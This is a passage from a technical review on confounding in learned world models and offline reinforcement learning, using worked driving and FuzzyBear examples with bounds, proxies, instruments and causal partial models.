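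*Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) separates three reasons why a model's predictions may change little when the action changes. In its simulated environment, different actions often led to similar states, and rendering erased many of the remaining differences. The model then lost part of what was still visible. Only this last loss comes from the model, and detecting it requires knowing the true result of each alternative action. The study measured the size of the predicted change but left testing its direction to future work.

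Published measurements on video and related models vary in how much they show:

- For driving video, *Diffusion Transformer World-Action Model for AV Scene Prediction* (2026) varied the steering input over its usual range in 40 held-out scenes and measured how far the predicted scene shifted sideways. The rank correlation between steering and shift was +0.81 for a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and −0.18 for a model that predicted the future directly. The diffusion model always shifted the scene in the right direction when the shift was large enough to detect, but that was the case in only 18 of the 40 scenes.
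- *Marionette* (2026), a model of animated characters, replaced a character's true sequence of actions with a shuffled one. The error in the predicted pose rose by 31%, from 0.272 to 0.357. The true sequence gave the lower error in 33 of 48 segments, where a model that ignored its input would manage about 24.
- *UWM-JEPA* (2026) asked for the direction of motion at a moment the model could not observe. Accuracy was 0.770 with the correct actions and 13 points lower with wrong ones. With no actions at all it was still 0.733, so the model got most of its accuracy from the starting state.

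These results rule out a model that ignores its actions entirely, but they are much weaker evidence that the predicted effects are the right size. None of the three figures compares the predicted effect of an alternative action with the effect it would really have had. A recorded video cannot provide that comparison. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gets it by rerunning the same scene with a different action in CARLA, a driving simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026) instead relies partly on three annotators, who looked for defects in 960 predicted videos of robots carrying out actions that differed from the recorded ones. The annotators did not know which of six models had made each video.

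Swap tests are still uncommon. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that most benchmarks measure output quality without checking whether the output changes appropriately with the action, and proposes running a model on two action sequences that differ at a single step. Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) make the same criticism in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* and propose auditing models by their response to small changes in the action. The survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the standard as "intervention fidelity, not conditioning".

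*CAER* (2026) builds the comparison into training. It withholds the action from a video model 10% of the time, so that the model learns to predict both with and without it. Training then gives more weight to the parts of the image where the two predictions differ. The prediction without the action estimates p(s'|s), the distribution of next states under the behaviour policy. The method can strengthen a weak signal about the effect of actions, but if the policy always takes the same action in a given state, p(s'|s) and p(s'|s,a) are identical throughout the data and there is no difference to amplify.

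A model can pass a test of whether it responds to actions and still be confounded. The pooled driving model from the first section responds strongly to the action, but in the wrong direction. Detecting this error in real traffic would require data with randomized actions.

### What the action label records

Whether logged and planned actions are consistent depends on what the log records. A robot's log may contain the command sent to a motor, the movement the motor made, or both. The difference matters because the environment partly determines the movement.

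Suppose an operator always commands a gripper to close fully. In half of the attempts, an object stops the fingers 4 cm apart and the robot lifts it. In the other half, the fingers close to 0 cm and there is nothing to lift. If the log records the measured width as the action, a perfectly fitted model will predict certain success after "4 cm" and certain failure after "0 cm", so a planner will command 4 cm. The fingers will then barely touch the object if there is one, and stop in the air if there isn't. The measured width predicted success only because it indicated whether an object was there, which commanding a width does not change. A model trained on the commands would instead give the correct success rate for closing the gripper, which is one half.

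Commands also have a weakness as labels, because the same command can have different effects on different hardware. If a worn motor carries out only 80% of each command, and each unit of real movement shifts an object by 0.5, the model will learn an effect of 0.4 per unit commanded, which is correct for that robot. If the motor is replaced with a new one that carries out the whole command, every movement planned with the model will overshoot by 25%.

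Delays cause a subtler mismatch. Suppose each action takes effect one step late, so that s' = s + 0.5 × (previous action), and an operator holds each action for five steps before choosing a new one at random around zero. The current action then equals the previous one in four steps out of five. A model that predicts the change in state from the current action alone will estimate an effect of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, although the immediate effect is zero. The model will predict this operator's data fairly well, but if a planner changes its action at every step, each response will arrive one step later than predicted. Including earlier actions in the input solves the problem if the operator changed actions often enough to distinguish the current action from the previous one (again, persistent excitation).

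### Actions inferred from video

Most video has no action labels. In *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), Schmidt and Jiang train two networks together to infer the missing actions. An inverse model takes the past frames and the next frame and outputs a short code z, called a latent action. A forward model takes the past frames and z and reconstructs the next frame. Since z is too small to hold a whole image, the hope is that it will hold only the action that produced the change.

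This training does not distinguish the agent's actions from other causes of change. Suppose that, from one frame to the next, the driver's action causes a change with variance 1 and another car causes an independent change with variance 4. If z is a single number, storing the driver's part leaves an error of 4 and storing the other car's part leaves an error of 1, so training will store the other car's part. A planner that then searches over values of z is choosing what the other car does, and it may well pick a future in which the other car makes way.

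Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, prove this for linear models. When the changes are uncorrelated with the current frame, training amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance in the data. In their simulations, with 8-dimensional actions and 128-dimensional observations, the code captured the action almost perfectly if nothing else moved, and independent sensor noise at half the strength of the signal did little harm. Structured changes caused by other agents entered the code only after the action had when they were half as strong as the agent's own effects. When they were twice as strong, they entered first, and no code size excluded them.

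A larger code avoids the competition for space, but not the underlying problem. The forward model has to reconstruct everything in the next frame, including events that the past frames did not determine, and z is its only source of information about them. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* that, for linear models, the best possible fit always uses a code that depends on these outside events if they vary in every direction of the observation.

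Lee and colleagues also demonstrate the leak in LAPA, a nonlinear latent-action model, using pairs of robot videos that show the same movement, one with the original arm and one with a different arm edited in. They gave the inverse model a current frame with the original arm and a next frame with the edited arm, then had the forward model predict the next frame from the current frame and z. The prediction showed the edited arm, so z carried some of the next frame's appearance and not just the movement. Measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score for image similarity in decibels, the prediction's match with the original next frame fell by 7.3 dB. Its match with the edited next frame was only 1.9 dB below what the model achieved when both input frames showed the edited arm.

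The behaviour policy affects these codes too. Zhang and colleagues model the action as a fixed function of the observation plus a random part, and find that the more deterministic the policy is, the less information the code contains about the action. In the lane example, if a = −s in every frame, the forward model can predict s' = 0.5s without any code, so z need not represent steering. Expert demonstrations are a poor source of latent actions for the same reason that they are a poor source of labelled ones.

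A few true labels help a lot. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, labeling 1% of the data was enough to make the code follow the action despite strong interference from other agents. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin and colleagues train nonlinear models with a small number of labels and report that these help even in scenes without distracting movement, where all their methods already work well. Lee and colleagues show why labels help. Predicting any target that outside events barely affect, such as the true action, pushes the code to stay the same when only those events change. Training on pairs of videos that show the same action against different backgrounds has a similar effect.

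Their nonlinear test used a small grid in which a controlled square moved while a row of pixels flickered at random. As the flicker grew stronger, the ordinary model stored more of it in the code, but the models with either extra objective did not. This shows that the objectives keep noise out of the code. Because the square always followed the same winding path, its position determined its action, so the test cannot show whether the model would predict a different move correctly.

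Low leakage can also result from a forward model that barely uses the code. *CLAW* (2026) measures both how much the prediction depends on the code and how well a code inferred in one context transfers to another. In three environments, one version of its model had less leakage than the full method, but only because its forward model hardly used the code, and that version also planned poorly.

*Latent Action World Models for Control with Unlabeled Trajectories* (Alles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the true action in the model. Where a label is missing, an inverse model infers a latent action, a decoder turns it into a motor command, and the transition model receives that command. The policy may choose only latent actions that are likely under the data, which limits its use of actions the data do not cover. With labels on 5% of the data, the method averaged a normalised score of 62.4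 across three simulated robots with four datasets each. A comparable model scored 45.9 when trained only on the labelled 5% and 63.3 when trained with all the labels.

The gain was larger on exploratory data. The average rose from 24.7 to 54.2 on the exploratory datasets but only from 56.9 to 61.2 on the expert datasets, and one robot's expert score fell from 69.1 to 52.4. We would expect this pattern if recovering the missing labels depends on varied actions. Each experiment used the full state of a single simulated robot, so the results provide little evidence about video in which other things move.

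Lee and colleagues also assume that whoever produced the data ignored the outside events when choosing actions. A driver who brakes because another car brakes violates this assumption. A code that mixes the two cars' movements then misrepresents what the driver controls, and even a perfect label for the driver's braking would leave the other car as a confounder.

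## Logged actions with unrecorded causes

Even a log that labels every action correctly may omit what the person who acted was responding to. The standard model of this situation is the confounded Markov decision process. In the version that Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026) use in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, each step has three parts:

- The environment draws a hidden value u.
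- The demonstrator, who observes both the state s and u, chooses an action a = f_A(s, u).
- The environment returns a reward f_Y(s, a, u) and a next state f_S(s, a, u).

The log contains everything except u. When a learner chooses the actions, its policy π(a|s) replaces f_A, and the other two functions stay the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the formalism to 2019 and 2020 papers by Zhang and Bareinboim and by Kallus and Zhou.

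Drivers may brake because of road or weather conditions that the log does not record, as Liao, Ren and Yang (2026) point out in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who chooses treatments partly by early warning signs and clinical intuition, which never enter the medical record. Doctors also withdraw treatment when a patient moves to comfort care, and Liao and colleagues warn that a policy trained on records without that context may learn to withdraw treatment too.

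Engineers create the same problem when they collect data with better sensors than the deployed robot will have. Juliani and colleagues demonstrate this with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose full observation is 11 numbers. Without the thigh joint angle, a standard learning agent performed less than half as well as one with all 11. Training on logs from a demonstrator with the full observation did not close the gap, even with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data. That method addresses missing coverage, a separate problem from confounding.

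### Two environments with the same log

In the driving example, the hidden value is whether the lead car is braking. On a second, hypothetical road, drivers brake at random in 34% of moments and the lead car is irrelevant. Braking itself is dangerous there because the cars behind follow too closely. It raises the probability of a near-collision to 0.163, from 0.055 when drivers keep their speed.

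In 10,000 moments on the second road, we would expect 554 near-collisions after 3,400 decisions to brake and 366 after 6,600 decisions to keep speed. The first road gives the same counts once we leave out the lead car. But a planner should brake on the first road and keep speed on the second. A learning algorithm receives the same data from both roads, so it must give the same answer for both, which is wrong for one of them. More records would only make its estimates of the shared counts more certain.

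Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any environment that fits the graph of a confounded Markov decision process, there is another with the same logged transition probabilities and expected rewards but different interventional ones. In their example, the best policy in the true environment is to choose the action that matches the state. In the alternative environment, which would produce the same log, the action affects neither the reward nor the next state.

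A quantity is non-identifiable when the available data and assumptions do not determine it, however large the sample. Yu therefore asks for an identification argument as well as adequate coverage of the actions.

### What the log does establish

The log still rules out some values. Take one state, and divide the moments in the log into those in which the driver chose action a and those in which he chose something else. If someone had set the action to a every time, nothing would have changed in the first group, so its contribution is the recorded frequency p(y,a). In the second group, an unknown fraction q would have had the outcome y. Therefore

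p(y|do(a)) = p(y,a) + (1 − p(a)) × q.

Since q lies between 0 and 1,

p(y,a) ≤ p(y|do(a)) ≤ p(y,a) + 1 − p(a).

*Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) credits these "natural bounds" to Charles Manski and James Robins, and notes that they hold for any causal structure. In the driving example, the bounds give the following intervals.

| Action | Fitted probability of a near-collision | Lower bound | Upper bound | True interventional probability |
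|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.055 | 0.037 | 0.377 | 0.254 |
| Brake | 0.163 | 0.055 | 0.715 | 0.074 |

The intervals overlap, so the log cannot rank the two actions. No other numbers would have helped. For any two actions a and b,

p(y,a) ≤ p(a) ≤ 1 − p(b) ≤ p(y,b) + 1 − p(b),

so the lower bound for one action never exceeds the upper bound for another. Without further assumptions, a log can't show that one action is better than another in the same state.

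The width of each interval is 1 − p(a), the share of moments in which the demonstrator did something else. If he always took the same action in a state, the interval for that action shrinks to a point, because his choice does not depend on u. A model needs variation in his actions to learn about alternatives, but when he has hidden reasons for those actions, the variation also makes the effect of each one less certain.

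The uncertainty grows with the length of the sequence. If the demonstrator takes each planned action with probability 0.9 and u is drawn afresh at every step, then after ten steps the log determines the outcome with a weight of only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and the bounds leave the remaining 0.65 open.

### Recording or reconstructing the hidden cause

The simplest remedy is to record what the demonstrator responded to, such as the tail light, and use back-door adjustment. This assumes that nothing else relevant remains hidden.

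A log that lacks the hidden variable may still contain a proxy, a recorded variable that depends on it. Suppose a detector reports whether the lead car is braking, and is right 90% of the time whether or not it is, regardless of what the driver behind does. Adjusting for the detector's output as if it were always correct gives a near-collision probability of 0.102 for keeping speed and 0.115 for braking. Both estimates are closer to the truth than the fitted ones, but they still rank the actions in the wrong order.

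If we know the detector's error rate, we can correct the counts for its errors. The log would contain 900 moments in which the driver kept speed and the detector reported braking, and 5,700 in which he kept speed and it didn't report braking. Let m be the number of moments in which he kept speed behind a car that really was braking. Then 0.9m + 0.1(6,600 − m) = 900, so m = 300, as in the original table. The same calculation on the near-collisions gives 240, so the estimated rate is 240/300 = 0.8, which is the true rate. Both calculations require dividing by 0.9 − 0.1. If the detector were right only half the time, this divisor would be zero, and the detector's reports would contain no information about whether the car was braking. A divisor close to zero would magnify sampling errors.

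The proxy's error rate is usually unknown. Proximal methods use a second proxy instead, assuming that the two proxies are related only through the hidden variable and the recorded ones. They also need a matrix version of the condition that the divisor is not zero. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos apply such a method to model-based reinforcement learning, but it corrects only the expected rewards. Their transition model still averages over the hidden context u using its distribution under the expert, p(u|s,a), so it does not give p(s'|s,do(a)).

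*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that conditioning on noisy proxies corrected for confounding in three simulated one-step problems, where the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The driving example shows why this may not work with worse proxies.

An instrument is a variable that changes the action, is unrelated to the hidden cause, and affects the outcome only through the action. Suppose an alert sounds in the car at random, and drivers who hear it always brake when the car ahead is braking and brake 80% of the time otherwise. They then brake in 86% of the moments with the alert, and the natural bounds for braking, computed from these moments alone, narrow to between 0.071 and 0.211. The interval for keeping speed is still narrowest without the alert, at 0.037 to 0.377, so the two intervals still overlap. The sharp bounds in *Assumptions and Bounds in the Instrumental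 Variable Model* (2024), which also use comparisons between moments with and without the alert, give the same intervals here.

A common instrumental-variable estimate is the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the action. The alert lowers the near-collision rate from 0.092 to 0.074 and raises the braking rate from 0.34 to 0.86, so the estimated effect of braking is −0.018/0.52 = −0.035. The true average effect is −0.18. The estimate has the right sign but is much too small in magnitude, because the alert mostly changes the behaviour of drivers who are not behind a braking car, for whom braking makes no difference. Reading −0.035 as the average effect would require assuming that braking is equally useful to both groups. The alert would also stop being a valid instrument if it made drivers steer more carefully.

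There may be no single data set with a suitable instrument or proxy. Liao and colleagues combine several data sets, so that a proxy recorded in one can help interpret the actions recorded in another. In the simplest case, they prove that the loss from choosing a policy this way shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. The proof requires knowing which parts of the environment differ between the data sets, and it requires the proxies to meet conditions like the ones above.

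### Limiting the influence of the hidden cause

A sensitivity analysis assumes that confounding exists but limits its strength. The fitted model in effect assumes that the drivers who braked would have had near-collisions at a rate of 0.055 if they had kept speed, the same as the drivers who did keep speed. Suppose instead that the two groups' rates under the same action may differ by a factor of up to Γ. Keeping speed is then still safer as long as Γ is below 0.163/0.055 = 2.9, the ratio of the two fitted risks. If Γ is larger, either action could be safer.

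In the example, the drivers who braked would have had near-collisions at a rate of 0.639 if they had kept speed. This is 11.5 times the rate of the drivers who did keep speed, so the true Γ is far above the limit. An analyst with only the log would have to use knowledge of traffic to judge whether a factor of 3 was plausible.

Continuous actions such as steering angles make some limit of this kind necessary, because the demonstrator chooses any exact angle with probability zero and the natural bounds therefore run from 0 to 1. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) assumes a limit on how quickly outcomes change, both with the action and with the kind of situation in which the demonstrator would choose it. If a driver steered by 2 degrees, the result of steering by 3 degrees must then be close to what the log shows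 for angles between 2 and 3, but the result of steering by 30 degrees could be very different.

### Planning for the worst case

A planner can also accept the uncertainty and choose the action with the best worst case. In the driving example, the worst-case near-collision rate is 37.7% for keeping speed and 71.5% for braking, so the planner would keep speed, which is the wrong choice. The interval for keeping speed is narrower because drivers kept speed more often. The worst-case rule guarantees a near-collision rate of at most 37.7% here, but it tends to favour whatever the demonstrators usually did.

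Huang and colleagues found worst-case planning more successful in three simulated mazes. In each, the demonstrator could see a hazard that was hidden from the agent. The demonstrator usually took a short route and waited whenever it was unsafe, while a minority of the demonstrations followed a longer, safe route. In the first maze, wind could blow the agent into lava next to the short route. Because the demonstrator waited for the wind to pass, moving forward there almost always leads to the goal in the log, but it is dangerous for an agent that can't sense the wind.

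The CauCRL method trains a model with two action inputs: the action to evaluate and the action the demonstrator chose. Training fits the model to the log when the two actions match, and pushes its predictions towards states from a separate set of poor runs, such as the lava, when they differ. To predict the effect of moving forward, the method samples an action the demonstrator might have chosen in that state, then runs the model on both actions. The predicted result of moving forward is therefore worse at spots where the demonstrator waited more often.

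The comparison method, ordinary contrastive reinforcement learning, learns which future states tend to follow each action in the log. The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Hidden hazard | CauCRL | Ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy Corridor | wind, redrawn at every step | 0.919 | 0.513 |
| PointMaze | three swamp cells, each active with probability 0.3 at every step | 1.00 | 0.347 |
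| AntMaze | two rockfall zones, each active with probability 0.4 per episode | 0.815 | 0.629 |

In PointMaze, CauCRL took the detour every time and the ordinary method never did. The ordinary method's success rate was almost exactly 0.7³ = 0.343, the probability that all three swamp cells are inactive, as we would expect from an agent that ignores the hazard.

The AntMaze result is weaker evidence for worst-case planning from logs, because CauCRL also trained on forced crossings there, in which the experimenters overrode a demonstrator's decision to wait and recorded the collisions. This amounts to adding an experiment. All three mazes also had a safe detour, so caution had little downside. In the windy corridor, caution meant taking 39 steps instead of 13. A method that assumes the worst would do less well if the short route were safe, or if the demonstrator's behaviour had some unexplained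 variation on every route.

### Adding randomised trials

*Credible Bounds for Causal Quantities with Continuous Outcomes* (2026) notes that experiments can sample from an interventional distribution even when observational data do not identify it. If a random number determines whether the car brakes, the lead car's behaviour cannot influence that choice, so the average result of each action directly estimates its effect.

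One way to use these trials is to add them to the existing log and fit one model to all the data. Bareinboim and colleagues analyse an algorithm that pools data this way and show that its estimates are consistent if there is no unmeasured confounder. With a confounder, the logged cases can outweigh the trials. Adding 50 trials of keeping speed to the 6,600 logged cases would raise the estimated risk only from 0.055 to about 0.057. The pooled estimates would rank braking as safer only after about 3,200 trials of each action.

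It is better to keep the log and the trial data separate and combine what each establishes. If trials show that the risk of keeping speed is 0.254, the equation behind the natural bounds gives q = (0.254 − 0.037)/0.34 = 0.64, which is the risk that the drivers who braked would have faced if they had kept speed. Calculating q requires both the log and the trials, and its value shows that these drivers had good reasons to brake. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) generalises this approach with an algorithm that takes a causal graph and approximates the tightest possible bounds on such quantities from any combination of logs and experiments.

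Juliani and colleagues use confounded logs to speed up learning by trial and error. If no reward exceeds b and γ is the discount on future rewards, they define an upper bound V̄ on the value of each state by

V̄(s) = max_a { p(a|s) × [r(s,a) + γ E V̄(s')] + (1 − p(a|s)) × [b + γ max_s' V̄(s')] }.

The first bracket uses the average reward and next states in the log. The second covers the moments when the demonstrator took a different action, and assumes the best possible reward and next state. Together they extend the upper natural bound to a sequence of actions.

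The agent then learns in the real environment and receives an extra reward of γV̄(s') − V̄(s) for each move, which directs it towards promising states. A standard theorem guarantees that rewards of this form do not change which policy is best, even if the logs contain errors, though such errors can slow the agent down. Juliani and colleagues report that agents using this method consistently outperformed agents without the extra reward and agents whose extra reward ignored confounding. Their version for continuous actions approximates V̄ in several ways, for instance by averaging over logged actions instead of taking the maximum, so the result is not necessarily an upper bound.

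### Testing a fitted model

The confounded model has a lower expected loss on held-out records from the same drivers than a model with the correct interventional probabilities would have. In the driving example, this loss, the average of −log p_θ(s'|s,a), is 0.29 per moment for the confounded model and would be 0.40 for the interventional one. Someone who selects models by held-out loss would therefore reject the one that a planner needs.

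Other checks on the same log have similar limits. A Markov decision process requires the next state to depend on the past only through the current state and action. Bareinboim and colleagues show that a confounded log can pass a test for this Markov property, because the observational and interventional distributions can both have it.

Additional variables can help reveal a hidden cause. One example is a negative control outcome, which the suspected cause can affect but the action cannot. A driver's braking, for instance, does not make the car ahead turn off the road a moment later. If the two are associated in the log, an unrecorded event probably explains both, such as the lead car slowing down for the turn. Finding no association is reassuring only if the hidden cause also affects the control outcome.

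Developers can test the model directly by randomising actions. Suppose a car keeps its speed at 50 randomly chosen moments, on a closed track where the lead car brakes as often as it does in traffic. The fitted model predicts about 3 near-collisions (50 × 0.055), but the true expectation is about 13 (50 × 0.254). If the developers reject the model after 8 or more near-collisions, they have a 96% chance of detecting the error, and less than a 1% chance of rejecting the model if it was right. Fifty braking trials would be less informative, because the model predicts about 8 near-collisions and the true expectation is about 4.

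Resani and Shi ran a more detailed test in a simulator with four objects and three irrelevant variables. A hidden context gave the irrelevant variables a 0.95 correlation with the action, which Resani and Shi reversed in the test data. A model that had to assign each action to a single variable chose an irrelevant one every time. When it was also trained on which variable responded first in paired simulator runs, it identified the right object in 99.95% of cases, though the researchers also changed another training setting. The model with the lowest prediction error had no mechanism for identifying the object.

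On real roads, a safety driver can undo the randomisation. The lead car will be braking in about 15 of 50 trials of keeping speed. If the safety driver takes over in all 15 and the developers discard those trials, the remaining 35 will produce fewer than one near-collision on average. Keeping speed would then look even safer than in the original log.

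## Multi-step models that leave out what the policy observed

A model that predicts several steps ahead from a starting state and a list of actions can be confounded, even when an agent learns it from its own experience and logs every observation it acted on. The agent chose its later actions after seeing intermediate observations that the model isn't given.

Engineers build such models because generating images takes a lot of computation, and most of what an image contains is irrelevant to the choice of action. Rezende and colleagues call a model that neither generates nor receives all the observations between the start and the outcome a "partial model". At the extreme, it receives none of them and updates an internal state from the actions alone. Anything the policy used that the model lacks is then a confounder, even though it is in the log. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022)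 lists the problem under the heading of confounded partial models.

### FuzzyBear

Rezende and colleagues illustrate the error with a small decision problem called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest, meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability, and then hugs the bear or runs away. The reward is 1 for hugging a teddy, −0.5 for hugging a grizzly, and 0 for running. Suppose the agent hugged 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies under its past policy. In 1,000 visits, it would be expected to hug 450 teddies and 50 grizzlies, and to run from 50 teddies and 450 grizzlies.

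| Bear | Hugs | Total reward from hugs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| teddy | 450 | 450 | 50 |
| grizzly | 50 | −25 | 450 |

The 500 hugs earned 425, so a model that predicts the reward from the sequence "visit, hug" converges to 0.85. An agent that hugged whatever it met would earn 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 on average. This is the same error as in the driving example, with the bear as the confounder. The model weights teddies by 0.9 because a hug in the log is evidence of a teddy, but a planner that decides in advance to hug will meet a teddy only half the time.

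A variant called AvoidFuzzyBear adds the option of staying home for a reward of 0.6. The sequence model predicts a reward of 0.85 for going to the forest, so a planner that uses it goes there. If the planner carries out its plan regardless of what it meets, it earns 0.25 on average. If it looks at the bear and plans again, it can earn 0.5, which is still less than the reward for staying home.

The error grows with the skill of the old policy, as it did with the more attentive driver. If that policy responds correctly to each bear with probability c, the model's value for "visit, hug" is c − 0.5(1 − c) = 1.5c − 0.5. This value is correct, at 0.25, when c is 0.5. It passes 0.6 when c is about 0.73 and reaches 1 for a perfect policy, although no policy can earn more than 0.5 in the forest. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version, in which a model learns that leaving the hospital makes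 patients more likely to be healthy.

Leaving out the intermediate observations does no harm if the starting state and the actions fully determine them, or if the agent chose its later actions without looking at them. But an agent that acts blindly needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting states. The model also remains accurate for the policy that produced the data. That policy hugs on half of its visits and actually earns 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425 per visit.

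### Why fixing the actions is not enough

A model that returned the effect of do(visit) and do(hug) would predict an average reward of 0.25 for visiting and hugging, and 0 for visiting and running. A planner with this model would correctly stay home for a reward of 0.6. If the reward for staying home were only 0.4, the planner would still stay home, even though an agent that hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies would get an average reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in the forest.

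The right second action depends on the bear, just as the right driving action depended on the tail light. Valuing the trip correctly therefore requires a policy intervention, and the model must include something the new rule can respond to.

### Recording a variable between the state and the action

The designers of an agent control how it computes its actions, so they can add a variable to the computation and log it. Rezende and colleagues have the agent first draw a variable z from a distribution m(z|s), where s is its internal state, and then draw the action from π(a|z). Since the state influences the action only through z, conditioning on z blocks the back-door path. For example, z can be the agent's intended action, which an exploration rule occasionally replaces with a random one.

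The resulting causal partial model keeps its own internal state h, which summarises the starting state and all the actions and values of z so far. It learns p(z|h), the probability of each value of z, and p(y|h,z,a), the distribution of the outcome y. Back-door adjustment then gives the result of any new rule ψ:

p(y|h,do(ψ)) = Σ_z p(z|h) × Σ_a ψ(a|h,z) × p(y|h,z,a).

In FuzzyBear, with the intended action as z, the model learns these values after a visit to the forest.

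| Intended action | Probability | Probability of a teddy | Value of hugging | Value of running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hug | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| run | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0 |

Always hugging is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, the correct interventional value. The best rule is to follow the intention, which is worth 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, so a planner in AvoidFuzzyBear stays home. The misleading 0.85 is still in the table, but it now applies only when the agent intends to hug. The planner cannot choose that intention, so it has to treat it as a chance event.

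The log contains evidence for the −0.35 only if exploration sometimes makes the agent hug when it intended to run. Without exploration, positivity fails and the model must extrapolate. The amount of exploration affects the sequence model but not the values in the table. If a random choice between hugging and running replaces one intention in ten, the sequence model's value for hugging falls from 0.85 to 0.79.

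Even after this repair, the model can evaluate only rules that respond to z, the earlier actions and the starting state, and it assumes that m(z|s) stays the same. Its best value is 0.425 rather than 0.5 because the old policy's intentions were sometimes wrong. Collecting new data with the improved policy and retraining the model can close this gap.

The choice of z determines which rules the planner can consider and how much the model has to generate.

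| Choice of z | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's whole internal state | includes everything the policy used | expensive to predict, and irrelevant details add variance |
| the policy's action probabilities | distinguish any situations in which the probabilities differ | a continuous quantity, which is awkward for a tree search |
| the intended action | has few possible values and is easy to predict | carries no information if the policy acts at random |
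| a cluster of similar observations or probabilities | designers can choose the number of clusters | may not fully block the back-door path |
| nothing | costs nothing | works only if the policy ignored its observations, and allows only fixed sequences |

In FuzzyBear, the action probabilities would work better than the intended action. The old policy hugs a teddy with probability 0.9 and a grizzly with probability 0.1, so the probabilities reveal which bear is present. A planner could then find the rule that earns 0.5. If the old policy had hugged each bear half the time, the probabilities would not distinguish them.

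### Experiments with and without the variable

Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated the model that each would produce with unlimited data. When the model included the intended action, the best value that planning found was always at least as high as what the old policy earned, and an agent could always achieve it in the real environment. The planner could improve on an old policy that tended to hug grizzlies and run from teddies by doing the opposite of what the agent intended. When the model left out the intended action, the predicted values became more unrealistic as the old policy improved.

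They also trained models on AvoidFuzzyBear data from a policy that went to the forest half the time and then acted correctly with probability 0.9, as in the worked example. They then used each model to train a new policy entirely on simulated experience. The policy trained with the model that lacked z earned less than 0.6 in the real environment, although the model predicted more than 0.6. The policy trained with the causal model earned the optimal 0.6, as the model predicted.

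Planning by tree search gave a similar result. Expectimax, which takes the maximum over the agent's choices and the average over chance events, consistently chose the forest when it used the model without z, but solved the task when it used the model with z.

MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, plans with a learned model in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. Its model updates an internal state from the actions alone, but Rezende and colleagues found that MuZero did surprisingly well in random environments. They traced this to several features of its search.

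MuZero estimates the value of the position after each action. Its estimate after "visit" is correct, because the agent decides to visit before it meets a bear. With the 90% policy this estimate is 0.425, which makes the search less likely to explore the forest further. The search also favours actions that the agent usually takes, so it explores hugging less if the agent seldom hugs. The researchers therefore tested MuZero with teddies in 55% of encounters, so that an agent with a good policy would hug more often than not.

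These features reduce the effect of the error but don't remove it. MuZero averages the estimates from all the positions it has examined, so the correct one counts for less as the search continues. For example, averaging one estimate of 0.425 after "visit", one of 0 for running and four of 0.85 for hugging gives 0.64, which is already higher than the 0.6 for staying home.

The researchers then used MiniPacman, a simplified version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts. They trained every model on data from the same policy, so differences in exploration could not explain the results. The model without z earned visibly less reward, both with expectimax and with a search like MuZero's. With z, the MuZero-style search found a much better policy than the one that produced the data.

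The last environment was a 3D T-shaped maze where food appears at random on the left or the right. The models received three frames that did not show the food, followed by the actions of an agent that had learned to find it. Since this agent turns towards food, its turns reveal where the food is. The model without z therefore generated food too often. The causal model, which used the action probabilities as z, generated food in about half of its predictions, which is the correct rate.

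This result depended on sampling z from the model. When the researchers copied z from the real episode, the causal model consistently generated food, because the recorded z also contains information about what the agent saw. When the agent's policy became nearly deterministic late in training, the causal model's predictions became too optimistic even with sampled z. Rezende and colleagues recommend continued exploration to prevent this.

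### Which current models have this problem

Whether a world model can make this error depends on what it receives as it predicts further ahead. Zhu distinguishes models that predict observations from models that predict a latent state, a compressed summary of the observations. A more recent kind of partial model predicts the result of a "chunk" of actions at once. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a method called MAC. The table compares these models with MuZero, assuming they all learned from the 90% policy in FuzzyBear.

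| Type of model | Inputs while predicting ahead | Value of "visit, hug" |
|---|---|---|
| Observation model | actions and its own predicted observations | 0.25 |
| One-step latent model, such as Dreamer or LeWorldModel | actions and its own predicted latent states | 0.25 if it samples latent states that distinguish the bears |
| Action-chunk model, such as MAC | actions alone within each chunk, and its own predicted state between chunks | 0.85 if both actions are in the same chunk |
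| MuZero | actions and an internal state computed from the start and earlier actions | 0.85 |

An observation model samples a bear before predicting the reward for hugging it, so half of its simulated hugs are of grizzlies. A planner can also use the model to test a rule that chooses an action based on which bear was sampled.

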